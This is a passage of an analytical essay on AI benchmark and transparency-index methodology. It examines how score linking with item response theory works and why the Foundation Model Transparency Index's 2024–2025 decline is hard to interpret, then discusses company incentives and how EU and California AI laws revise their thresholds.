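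Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, averages the results of several tests in its Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on an earlier version of the index and 53 on version 4.3, which Artificial Analysis introduced in September 2026, although the model hadn't become worse. A new model that scored 57 on version 4.3 would be four points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but a reader who remembered the 61 would think it was four points behind. One model's scores on both versions are enough to reveal such a break, but learning how to correct for it would require both scores for many models.

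### Linking through anchor indicators

Sometimes nobody has scored the same companies on both full lists, but the lists have some indicators in common. If companies do equally well on these anchor indicators in both years while their total scores fall, the new indicators are probably harder. Testing specialists use this reasoning to compare pupils who sat different versions of an exam, and they normally make it precise with item response theory. In its two-parameter model, the probability that a company earns the point on an indicator is

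*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the company's overall openness and *b* is the indicator's difficulty. When they are equal, the company has a 50% chance of earning the point. The discrimination *a* determines how quickly that chance rises with openness. Because companies choose what to publish, *P* is best understood as the proportion of equally open companies that would disclose the fact.

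The researchers first estimate *a* and *b* for every indicator on the old list. They then assume that the anchors keep these values in the new edition, and use the anchors to estimate the companies' openness on the old scale. Finally, they estimate the difficulty of the new indicators from how those companies score on them.

A company with θ = 0.32 should score about 58 out of 100 on an old list whose indicators all have *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, because the formula gives *P* = 0.58. If the new indicators have a difficulty of 0.69, *P* drops to 0.41. The company's score would fall from 58 to 41, as in the chaining example, but here its openness would not have changed. The credibility of this explanation depends on the company's results on the anchors.

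#### Why saturated anchors are no use

The amount that an indicator reveals about a company's θ is called its information, and equals *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). With *a* = 1, it shrinks quickly as *P* approaches 1:

| Probability of earning the point | Information from one indicator | Standard error of θ with 25 such indicators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.0 |

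The information from separate indicators adds up, and the standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total. Researchers usually set the scale so that θ has a standard deviation of about 1. A score with a standard error of 2.0 is then useless, because the error is twice the typical difference between a company and the average. The product *P*(1 − *P*) has the same form as the formula for the number of pairs of companies that a yes-or-no indicator separates.

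The best anchors are indicators that about half the companies meet, and together they should resemble the whole list in subject and difficulty. Organizers will be tempted to keep the indicators that cause the least argument, but these are often ones that every company meets, which would make them very poor anchors.

A common rule of thumb in educational testing is that anchors should make up at least 20% of a test with 40 or more questions, although 30 anchors may be enough if the test is very long. By this rule, an index with 100 indicators needs 20 to 30 anchors, so the nine that the transparency index kept are too few even if the model suits disclosure.

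#### Whether disclosure fits the model

The statistical model assumes that one underlying trait explains a company's answers, apart from chance, so a company that publishes something difficult should normally publish the easy things too. Companies often don't follow this pattern, because what they disclose depends on what they sell and whom they compete with. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its model's weights but is far less transparent overall than Writer, which does not publish its own.

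The model also assumes that the indicators are independent of each other once the company's openness is known. Anthropic's repeated sentence about proprietary information breaks this assumption. The model would count the sentence's 27 uses as separate pieces of evidence, when they may all come from one decision by the company's lawyers. This would make the model's estimates look much more precise than they are.

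Linking also requires the anchors to be equally difficult in both years, an assumption that a new law could easily break. Suppose an index has nine anchors and 13 companies, five of which meet a certain anchor. If a law then forces all 13 to publish the information that anchor covers, the average score on the anchors rises by nearly seven percentage points even if nothing else changes. The linked results would wrongly show that companies had become more open in general, and the estimated difficulty of the new indicators would be too high. Testing specialists look for anchors whose difficulty has changed and remove them, but with nine anchors there are few to spare.

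The small number of companies is probably the worst problem. Fitting the model means estimating two parameters for each of 100 indicators, plus the openness of each of the 13 companies, from only 1,300 yes-or-no answers. Exam boards normally want several hundred test-takers for this model. If six of 13 companies earn a point, the 95% interval for the underlying proportion runs from about 19% to 75%. With *a* = 1, the estimate of the indicator's difficulty could then be off by about 1.3 in either direction, nearly twice the 0.69 difference that accounted for the entire fall in the example.

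Averaging over many indicators reduces the error only partly, because all the indicators are scored on the same 13 companies. The discrimination, *a*, is even harder to estimate. If the six companies that earn the point are also the six most open, the best-fitting value of *a* is infinite. A transparency index of this size would do better to score its companies on both the old and new indicator lists for one year and publish their scores on the unchanged indicators.

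#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has much more suitable data. Its Epoch Capabilities Index fits the same kind of curve to models' results on many benchmarks, with models in place of companies and benchmarks in place of indicators. A model tested on both an old benchmark and a new one links the two, so Epoch can add harder benchmarks without running every old model on them. Saturated benchmarks can stay in the index because they still help to place weaker models on the scale.

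The formula depends only on the difference between θ and *b*, so one can stretch or shift the whole scale without changing any predicted result. Epoch therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and estimates every other model's score relative to these two.

When Epoch adds new results, it refits its whole statistical model, so the scores of older language models can change even though nobody has retested them. OpenAI's o1, for example, scores 142.3 in one of Epoch's tables and 142.7 in a later one. A new result for another model can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark that o1 took, which in turn changes o1's estimated score. This method combines linking with recalculation of past scores, and it has the same drawback as UNDP's trends table, which is that readers comparing two scores should take both from the same table. The 0.4-point change for o1 is small compared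 with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

A single trait is also a more reasonable assumption for capability than for disclosure. Ren and colleagues explained most of the variation in models' capability scores with a single weighted sum. Building the same kind of index from safety benchmarks would be much riskier, because even benchmarks with the same label often rank models' safety differently. The formula would still give every model a score, and the scores could be linked from year to year, but they might not measure any single property called safety.

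## What the fall in transparency scores from 2024 to 2025 shows

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. The index team rounds the 2025 score to 40 in some places and 41 in others. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has declined and that the industry has lost the progress it made in 2024.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that several things changed at once. The 2025 edition used different indicators, covered different companies and gathered its information differently, and companies may have disclosed less about their newer models. Only the last of these would clearly be a fall in transparency. When Wan and colleagues compare only the companies that appear in both editions, the fall in scores shrinks by about two-thirds, even though the indicators and the way of gathering information still differ.

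### Different companies

The 2024 edition scored 14 developers and the 2025 edition scored 13, with nine in both. The five that left had averaged 62.6 in 2024, judging by the published scores and averages, and they included BigCode, that year's top scorer. The four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5 in 2025.

The nine shared companies went from an average of 55.3 to 49.2. The fall of 17.2 points in the overall average therefore has three parts:

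- 6.1 points come from lower scores among the nine shared companies.
- 2.6 points come from the departure of the other five.
- 8.5 points come from the arrival of the four newcomers.

The rule for including companies also changed. In 2024 the index scored only developers that agreed to submit a report. Bommasani and colleagues contacted xAI that year, but it didn't submit one, so it didn't affect the average. In 2025 xAI again submitted nothing, but the researchers compiled a report themselves and gave the company 14 points. Among companies that wrote their own reports, the average fell only from 57.9 to 54.1.

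Scoring companies that refuse to take part is an improvement, since an average of only volunteers probably overstates how open the industry is. But it also means the 2024 and 2025 averages describe different groups of companies.

### The nine companies in both editions

The table gives the scores of the nine shared companies, some of them worked out from published changes.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024–2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
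|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
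| Average of the nine | – | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 | |

Wan and colleagues omit AI21 Labs from a footnote listing the companies whose scores fell, although their main text counts it among them. Its score fell nine points, more than those of Amazon, Anthropic and Google, which the footnote includes. One passage in the paper also gives Anthropic 43 points and Meta 28, figures that may be left over from an earlier draft. Their final scores must be 46 and 31, because only those produce the published average of 40.69.

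All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. The average score of the other seven fell 1.9 points, from 56.0 to 54.1. Some of their individual scores rose or fell by much more, so the average change depends heavily on single companies. The average fell 7.3 points without IBM and rose 2.7 points without Meta.

The median change was a drop of six points, both among all nine companies and among the seven alone. A typical company scored somewhat lower in 2025, but the indicators had also changed and were in many places stricter.

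### Different indicators

The gap between IBM's and Meta's scores grew from four points in 2024 to 64 in 2025, so the new indicators were not simply harder by the same amount for every company. That would have lowered all scores by a similar amount.

Some of the gap surely comes from the companies' conduct, but the new indicators may also suit some companies better than others. Because 55 of the 100 indicators were written from scratch, a company couldn't rely on its previous answers and had to produce new ones. This favours a company willing to do that work, such as IBM, over one that mostly points to existing documents.

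Writer gained 11 of its 16 extra points in the downstream domain, which includes usage data, so it probably benefited from the rule on missing information. Some of its rise may reflect easier scoring.

The published totals don't show how much of the average company's drop of about six points came from the new indicators. If the new indicators lowered scores by ten points, the nine companies became about four points more transparent on average. If they were no harder than the old ones, transparency fell by about six points, minus any part of the drop caused by the change in who wrote the reports.

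### How information reached the scorers

In 2023 the researchers searched for information that companies had made public by September 15 (Stanford CRFM, 2023). In 2024 the companies wrote reports, which could include previously unpublished information. Bommasani and colleagues found that companies supplied new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This added only 14.2 points to the average score because some answers didn't meet the standard for a point.

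About two-thirds of the 2024 rise in the average score, from 37 to 58, came from new information that companies released through the index or while taking part in it. Without that information, the 2024 average would have been about 44.

The average score on data labour rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more companies said they used no data workers from outside their own organization. A web search would be unlikely to find this, because companies seldom announce what they don't do. The information is useful, but it doesn't necessarily mean that a company changed how it treats workers.

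AI21 Labs' score for the same model rose from 25 to 75. Roughly half of the 75 points came from new information, and the other half, some 37 points, came from information that was already public when the 2024 process began. The researchers had awarded only 25 points a few months earlier. They may have overlooked some of the public information or judged it more strictly, or AI21 Labs may have published more before the 2024 process began.

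A company's score also depends on its correspondence with the scorers. During the 2025 response phase, scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. This figure probably describes only the seven companies that wrote their own reports, because seven whole-number changes can average 9.71 (68 divided by 7), but changes for all 13 companies can't. If so, the seven averaged about 44 before they replied to their first scores and 54 afterward. AI21 Labs gained 19 points, more than twice its fall since 2024.

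The average gain is larger than the drops in score for Amazon, Anthropic, Google and AI21 Labs between the 2024 and 2025 editions. A company that was busy when the first scores arrived could easily have lost five or ten points without changing its general approach to disclosure.

#### Is refusing to file a report a loss of transparency?

At least part of the fall in scores reflects a real loss of transparency rather than measurement error. Companies' public reports contain facts that people can't find elsewhere, so when a company stops writing one, the public usually learns less.

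Participation fell sharply. Bommasani and colleagues report on the index's web page that 30% of the companies they contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024. These percentages slightly exaggerate the change, because the team contacted more companies in 2025, including some that had never taken part, such as Apple and Nvidia. But only seven of the 14 companies that submitted reports in 2024 did so again. Microsoft declined, and Stability AI didn't reply.

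The companies that don't submit reports may also be more secretive in general. In 2025 they averaged 25.0 points, less than half the 54.1 of those that did. Wan and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by looking at six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as open weights or a change log, which the researchers were unlikely to miss. Companies that wrote their own reports met 4.6 of these on average, and the others met 3.5. This gap is much smaller than the gap in total scores, so the reports themselves seem to account for most of the difference in total scores.

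However, all 13 companies met two of the six indicators, the change log and the terms of use, so those two can't be used to tell the groups apart. On the other four, which cover facts that were easy to find, the first group averaged about 2.6 and the second about 1.5, or about 58% of the first group's score. On the whole index, the second group scored 46% as much as the first. This suggests that much of the gap comes from the companies' general secrecy, although four indicators are very little evidence.

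### Mistral and Meta

Mistral's score fell the most, by 37 points, but the fall is hard to interpret because it has at least three possible causes. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. Its flagship changed from Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download, to Medium 3, a closed model. The indicators also changed.

Mistral scored zero in the upstream domain, down from 15 points the year before, and gaps in the search probably don't explain the drop. Wan and colleagues compared their team's findings with those of their AI agent. For Mistral's upstream indicators, neither found anything relevant that the other had missed, whereas the agent added information on 12 downstream indicators. Apparently, little public information existed about how Mistral built the model, though the company might still have supplied some in a report, as it did in 2024.

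Meta's score fell less, by 29 points, but its fall is better evidence of a change in conduct. Meta wrote its own report in both years and released its flagship's weights both times, so neither a missing report nor a switch to a closed model can explain the fall. It lost eight points upstream, 13 in the model domain and eight downstream.

Meta's documents suggest that its score fell partly because it disclosed less. In 2024 it earned credit for describing the behaviours it restricted in Llama 2, such as help with crime and unqualified medical advice, but it published nothing similar for Llama 4. It also stopped disclosing the instructions it gives to people who create training data, the stages of training, and the objective of each stage. The new indicators may still account for some of the 29-point fall, but Meta disclosed less in these areas whichever indicators are used.

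Neither Anthropic nor Mistral wrote its own report in 2025, but Anthropic engaged extensively with the researchers about the one they had compiled for it, and its score fell by only five points. How a company responds to the researchers' draft may matter as much as who writes it.

### Direct evidence of lost disclosures

The most convincing comparison would use the same companies and the same indicators. Wan and colleagues compare the companies scored in both years on the nine indicators that hadn't changed, but they report only examples, and they neither list the nine indicators nor give a score for them.

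Even a complete score would be weak evidence by itself. Scoring nine companies on nine indicators takes 81 decisions, and a fall of 6.1 points out of 100 would correspond to about five of them. At the 2025 rate, two scorers would initially disagree on more than that, about eight or nine. Any indicator that every company met in both years couldn't contribute to a fall. The score would still be worth publishing, because even so few indicators would reveal a very large drop.

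Anyone can check the examples by comparing the old and new documents. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations and 1.2 trillion tokens of data to train its model, and it estimated the energy used and the carbon emitted. In 2025, it disclosed none of these figures.

AI21 Labs gained points on six of the seven compute indicators in 2024, but met only two of nine in 2025. Some of its answers also became vaguer without affecting its score. In 2024 it listed 768 chips of one type and 2,048 of another, while in 2025 it gave only a total of "about 1,500 processors" and a rough split between suppliers.

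Still, AI21 Labs had published much of this only because the index's researchers asked for it. According to Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024), the company first disclosed the size of its data during the 2024 process. That figure remains public, but the company did not publish an equivalent for its newer model, Jamba 1.6. It did release Jamba 1.6's weights, which it hadn't done for its 2024 flagship, and Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* records a full answer to the new question about how the company acquires data. The company had become less open about computing but more open in other respects.

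Lost disclosures also differ in importance. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. This counts as a regression, but the partnership was already well known, so the public lost almost nothing. The loss of detail about how OpenAI enforces its usage policies matters more. The GPT-4 system card explained how reviewers and automated systems detect misuse and when the company suspends or bans users. For o3, the disclosure about enforcement was a remark that the model can refuse to use its image generator.

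The average score across all the compute indicators also fell, from 51% in 2024 to 26% in 2025, after rising from 17% in 2023. Wan and colleagues describe these indicators as largely unchanged, although one became two. In 2024, six companies published new information about how much computation they had used for training. In 2025, only IBM and Writer disclosed the amount for their final training run. The set of companies had changed, and most of the newcomers scored poorly on compute, but I think the fall in compute scores is the best evidence in the index of a decline that goes beyond one or two companies.

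These examples can't show the net change, and Wan and colleagues don't count how many disclosures disappeared and how many appeared for the first time. Without that count, someone could list improvements from IBM's answers and argue the opposite.

### How to settle the matter

The team could separate the effect of the new indicators by double scoring the nine companies' 2025 disclosures on the 91 old indicators that changed. This would take 819 decisions, or 1,638 with two scorers. The missing number is the average the nine companies would have earned on the old indicators in 2025. Three invented results show how much depends on it:

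| 2025 average on the old indicators | Change in disclosure since 2024 | Effect of the new indicators |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | +4.7 | −10.8 |
| 55 | −0.3 | −5.8 |
| 45 | −10.3 | +4.2 |

Each row adds up to the same fall of 6.1 points, apart from rounding. In the first row, companies became more transparent, but the new indicators lowered scores by more than that gain. Transparency fell considerably in the last row, and the new indicators made the fall look smaller.

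The result would probably be somewhat too low, because the companies wrote their 2025 reports to answer the new questions.

As a second check, the researchers could compile their own report on a company from public sources before reading the company's submission, then score both. Doing this for three or four companies would show how many points a company gains by writing its own report, which researchers can now only guess by comparing different companies. With the AI agent, this would take much less work than it did in 2023.

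### What people can and can't conclude

The 2025 scores can be compared with each other because every company was scored on the same indicators. IBM was far more transparent than xAI, and no plausible correction for who wrote the reports would change that. Small differences are less reliable. Google's two-point lead over Amazon, for example, is much smaller than the gains companies made by corresponding with the scorers. Anthropic's fourth place is more impressive than it looks, because the three companies above it all wrote their own reports.

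The evidence supports claims about particular disclosures and the fall in participation, but not the claims that transparency fell by 17 points or returned to its 2023 level. The six companies in all three editions averaged 35.8 in 2023, 53.8 in 2024 and 43.0 in 2025, and both the indicators and the method of gathering information changed between 2023 and 2025. IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history, but even that record is doubtful because BigCode earned its 85 on different questions.

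The index team was only partly careful in how it described the fall publicly. Its article for Stanford HAI, headlined "Transparency in AI is on the Decline", reports the fall from 58 to 40 "with this change in criteria in mind", which is a fair but brief warning. The next sentence cites the scores of Meta and Mistral as evidence that individual companies had become significantly less transparent, but doesn't mention Mistral's missing report. Stanford University (2025) repeated the phrase "general decline in transparency" on its news site.

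The claim became broader as it spread. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* lists four subjects on which nearly the whole industry scores poorly: training data, computation, usage and effects on society. It contrasts this with what leading companies disclosed in earlier years. The contrast is reasonable for computation, where scores fell, but misleading for effects on society, where companies averaged only 15% in 2024. Stanford HAI says that many of these areas have been opaque in all three years.

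The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, after the index replaced most of its indicators and added several secretive companies. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, the average fell from 56 to 54. Within that group, scores rose a lot at IBM and Writer and fell a lot at Meta.

The case for disclosure laws doesn't depend on a decline. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies met none of the five indicators on the properties of their training data, and only two disclosed what their model had cost to build. A legislator who thinks the public should know these things can cite those results. If the legislator also cites the 17-point fall, an opponent could point out that the questions had changed and dismiss the sounder evidence too.

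## Who changes the standard, and how companies respond

A company that loses points after a revision can blame the new questions, sometimes correctly. If the questions never change, companies lose that excuse, but they can learn to satisfy the wording while revealing very little. Organizers therefore have to consider how a revision changes companies' incentives as well as their scores.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to start measuring the energy its training runs use, and the equipment and staff would cost as much as the good publicity from one point is worth over three editions. If the indicator is permanent, the company breaks even after three editions. If each edition has a 50% chance of being the last in which the answer counts, the company gets credit for only two editions on average, and measuring is a poor investment. With a 10% chance, the average is ten editions.

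Revising an indicator does less harm than this suggests, because the new version often covers the same subject. A company that has measured its energy use can answer almost any question about it, while one that carefully worded a sentence to fit the old definition has to write another. Moderate revision therefore mostly hurts companies that worked on their wording, which is a point in its favour. Replacing whole subjects does more harm, since even good records may then earn no credit.

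### What a point is worth to a company

Companies seem to care less about earning a point on an index than about what their customers and lawyers want. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index published evaluations of their model's capabilities at release, but only four published evaluations of its risks. Each disclosure is worth one point, so the scoring can't explain the difference. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue the developer.

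Some companies may also disclose more because of who their customers are. The four that sell their models mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 points, compared with about 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of its risks and has reason to ask how it was made. But four companies are a small sample, and Amazon scored only 39.

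The index itself may mainly influence companies that fear coming last. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with safety. They scored between 31 and 46 and ranked fourth to seventh and ninth out of 13. Wan and colleagues think that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. They haven't tested this, and the five companies have much else in common. If they are right, raising the standard for everyone may achieve little, because a company can lose ten points and still rank in the middle.

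### Does being scored change conduct?

Some of the best evidence comes from tests of software that classifies faces as male or female. In 2017, researchers tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, and published the results under the companies' names. The products made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other groups. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the three companies' products again about a year later and added products from Amazon and Kairos.

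The three companies named in the first audit reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group, similar to what the first audit had found at the other three. General progress in the technology should have helped Amazon and Kairos too, so being named in public probably made a difference.

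The comparison has an important gap: nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have started from a much worse position and improved just as fast. It also covers only five companies, and the researchers didn't choose the first three at random. The named companies knew which photographs the audit used, so some of their improvement might not carry over to other faces. Still, a company had to change its product to do better on this test, while it can raise its score on a transparency index just by changing what it publishes.

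Bommasani and colleagues adopted this design for the 2024 transparency index, comparing companies the index had scored before with companies new to it. Based on the published scores, the eight returning companies averaged 58.3 points and the six newcomers 57.5, so a previous public score apparently made almost no difference.

The index may still have had an effect. The newcomers volunteered, could read the questions in advance, and wrote reports just as the returning companies did. The returning companies had gained 19 points on average since 2023. If the index caused part of that gain, it was probably because companies were asked direct questions rather than because they were embarrassed by an earlier score.

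Interviews are another way to study an index's influence. Ranking Digital Rights, a research and advocacy group, scores large internet and telecommunications companies on their policies for privacy and free expression. The media scholar Lauren Kogen (2022) studied its 2018 index using interviews, including with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and the group's internal documents. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Kogen concluded that the index had a clear influence.

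Interviews can reveal effects that don't show up in scores, such as an employee using a low rank to win an argument with management. But a company that agrees to an interview probably takes the index more seriously than one that doesn't, and employees who worked on its submission have reason to say that their work mattered. The study also had no comparison group of unranked companies.

Kogen also identified a problem on the readers' side, which Ranking Digital Rights' *10 Years of RDR* describes as the "RDR Paradox". The group publishes thousands of data points, but many people who might use them feel they lack the tools to analyse them. An index can put pressure on a company only if a journalist, investor or campaigner can turn its scores into a specific demand.

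The group's own counts of improvements are weaker evidence. It found that 17 of 22 companies had improved between 2017 and 2018, according to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin. In 2022, it credited 13 of 14 internet platforms and all 12 telecommunications companies with improvements. These counts don't include companies that the group didn't rank, so some of the improvements might have happened without the rankings.

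Almost any company can also find something to improve. If a company has a 5% chance of improving on each of 50 questions, independently and for reasons unrelated to the index, it has about a 92% chance of improving on at least one.

Evidence that an index influenced a company is more convincing when the company's change matches a particular lost point. New America's *Ranking—and Improving—Digital Rights* reports that Facebook lost points in the group's first index because its report on government requests didn't make clear which services it covered. Facebook then revised the report to say that it included Instagram and WhatsApp, among others. The change was small, but it is hard to think of another reason Facebook would have made it then.

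### Why companies decline to take part

The transparency index team contacted 23 companies in 2025. Seven wrote reports and the team compiled reports on six others, leaving ten unscored. Wan and colleagues name only nine of these. Zhipu AI and Stability AI didn't reply, while 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined.

Wan and colleagues give three of the reasons they heard, without saying which company gave which. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. Another said this kind of transparency was unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses, which is hard to accept because the three highest scorers all sell to businesses. A third said its team was too busy.

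Lack of time is a plausible reason. In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues hoped companies would connect the index to their internal record-keeping, so that it would add little work. In 2025, a company had four weeks, or up to six with an extension, to collect answers to 100 questions from its teams and decide what it could release. It then needed more time to reply to its first scores. The previous round took three months in all, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024). Wan and colleagues thank seven people at Google and four at IBM by name, and others at these companies presumably supplied some of the facts.

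Publishing the answers can also create risks. Google told the researchers that naming its data sources could help attackers plant harmful material in them, and that figures on computation could reveal trade secrets. It also pointed out that the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental impact.

IBM published the cost of building its model, about $10 million, so a company can disclose such a figure. Disclosure might still harm Google more, because competitors would presumably learn more from Google's figures than from those of a small model. The objection about environmental reporting is easier to answer, since a company can publish a figure and explain the calculation.

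A revision makes participation more work, because companies can't reuse their old answers. Fewer companies took part in the edition that replaced most of the questions, but nobody has shown that the new questions caused the drop, and they aren't among the three reported reasons.

How an index treats companies that refuse to take part also affects their incentives. xAI submitted nothing in 2025 and received 14 points. Microsoft, which had scored 62 the year before, declined and received no score. A company that expects a low score would prefer Microsoft's outcome. Wan and colleagues chose which non-participants to score according to their importance in the industry, but Microsoft and Nvidia are important too. An index could remove this incentive by announcing which companies it will score before it invites any to take part.

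### How laws update their own definitions

Legislatures face the same choice between a stable standard and a current one. Several laws use the amount of computation used to train a model to decide whether its developer has extra duties. Suppose training a model to have a certain capability takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations today, and better methods halve this amount every year. Two years later, it takes only 3 × 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁶, as in California, would then no longer cover new models with the same capability.

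The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a lower threshold. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which bring additional safety duties. The article also requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

The Commission does this by a delegated act, a rule that it writes within limits set by the law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each have three months to block the rule and can extend this by another three. This process is much faster than passing a new law. The Commission's power to adopt these rules runs until August 2029 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

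Article 53 gives the Commission a similar power over two lists of documentation. One covers what developers must keep for regulators, and the other covers what they must give to companies that build on their models. Wan and colleagues observe that the Act requires little public disclosure from these developers, so the Commission could revise both lists extensively without giving the public new information or affecting a transparency index.

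A Code of Practice, written by 13 independent experts, sets out one way for developers to comply, though they may show compliance in other ways. Article 56 requires the Commission's AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of such codes "as appropriate", particularly as technical standards emerge, but sets no interval. When Wan and colleagues published their paper, seven of the 13 companies they scored had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. If a revision made the code much stricter, some signatories might leave, just as companies can stop reporting to an index.

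Under California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, the legislature decides whether to change the standard. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties. The California Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether and how to update these definitions.

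The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* adds that the department must consider technological developments, international standards and the views of interested groups. If the legislature does not act on the recommendations, the old definitions remain in force.

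The definitions determine only which developers the law covers, so the department's annual task is more like choosing the companies for an index than rewriting its indicators. If the types of information that developers must publish become obsolete, new definitions won't update them.

Proposed amendments to SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model itself from 2027, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. An agency can respond faster than a legislature, but the companies it regulates may lobby it with less public attention. Europe's arrangement is a reasonable compromise, since the Commission can act quickly while elected politicians keep a veto.

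### When a law requires the disclosure

A new legal duty can make an indicator useless for ranking almost immediately. In 2025, seven of the 13 companies disclosed risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which they would, for example, withhold a model. The indicator separated 42 pairs of companies, the most possible with 13 companies. Wan and colleagues note that lawmakers in the United States and Europe have begun to require such thresholds. If the other six companies had to comply before the next edition, the indicator would no longer separate any pairs.

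All 13 companies met the indicators on terms of use, the change log, permitted users and permitted uses. Legal interests help explain some of these disclosures. Terms of use set out who is liable for what, so a developer has good reason to publish them even without an index.

The change may be gradual. The European duty to publish a summary of training data took effect in August 2025, yet in March 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues still found no summaries from the leading developers. They suspected that companies were taking advantage of the fact that the Commission could not enforce the duty until later that year. Wan and colleagues say penalties begin on August 2, 2026, and the Act gives models already on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. An organizer who retired the indicator when the duty took effect would have missed the chance to track which companies complied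 over the next two years.

Laws also cover only some of the companies in an index. According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, large developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. Smaller developers in the same index may have no such duty, so an indicator on frameworks could still separate companies by size. Even a covered company might risk the penalty. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company above the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

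Even when every company publishes a required document, an index can compare the documents' quality. Suppose a law lets developers report the size of their training data as a very broad range. A company that states "between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens" would comply and might well earn a point for disclosure. If the index required a figure to one significant digit, the indicator would distinguish between companies again and readers would learn something useful. Scorers would have to make finer judgements, though, especially about explanations that can't be reduced to a number.

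Regulation can also affect what companies put in their documents. Google's safety framework now covers harmful manipulation, which the European code lists as a systemic risk. Wan and colleagues treat this addition as evidence of the code's influence. An indicator on whether a framework mentions manipulation would soon measure little more than a company's awareness of the code. It would be better to ask what tests the company ran for manipulation and what it found.

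Checking whether a disclosure is true is harder, but an auditor can check a random sample instead of every statement. If ten of the 100 factual statements in a company's report are false, checking ten at random gives about a 67% chance of finding at least one false statement, and checking 20 gives about a 90% chance. The auditor needs access to the company's internal records, which an index team usually doesn't have. The index could instead award a point if a named outside auditor has checked a random sample and the company publishes the result, including any errors. An auditor whom the company pays may be lenient, so the auditor should choose the sample.

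### Rules for deciding when to revise

If organizers decide to change the indicators only after seeing the scores, companies may suspect them of trying to get a different result. Companies have less reason to suspect this if the organizers announce a rule for revisions beforehand.

The simplest rule is to revise at fixed intervals. Companies then know how long a disclosure will count, which addresses the uncertainty in the energy example. If organizers revise an index's list every second edition, half of the comparisons between consecutive editions cross a revision, compared with a quarter if they revise it every fourth. But a company could adopt an important new way of training models just after a revision, so a long interval needs an exception for urgent additions. Organizers could score these separately until the next scheduled revision.

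With a pass-rate trigger, organizers would review an indicator once enough companies meet it, for example 12 of the 13. In 2025 this threshold would have selected at least five of the 100 indicators: the four that every company met and the one on capability evaluations. That is few enough to consider each one carefully. However, the trigger can't detect when an indicator has become obsolete.

The pass rate also depends on which companies are in the index. Adding two secretive companies lowers it even if the other companies disclose as much as before, so organizers should calculate it only for companies scored in consecutive editions. If they delete every indicator whose pass rate reaches the trigger, the last company to comply may get credit for only one edition, which is little reward for a costly disclosure. Keeping these indicators on a public list of minimum practices would preserve some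 incentive to comply.

Advance notice is most valuable for facts that companies have to record as they happen. The 2025 transparency index added an indicator on the water used in a model's final training run. The team finalized the list of indicators in April and collected reports in May and June, about models that companies had already trained. A company that hadn't recorded its water use during training couldn't measure it afterward.

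However, advance notice also gives companies time to lobby against an indicator or prepare an answer that meets it but reveals little, and it lets them neglect indicators that will soon be dropped. Organizers could reduce these problems by announcing new subjects a year in advance and the exact wording only when reports are due. Notice alone may not produce disclosure, as the missing training-data summaries in Europe show.

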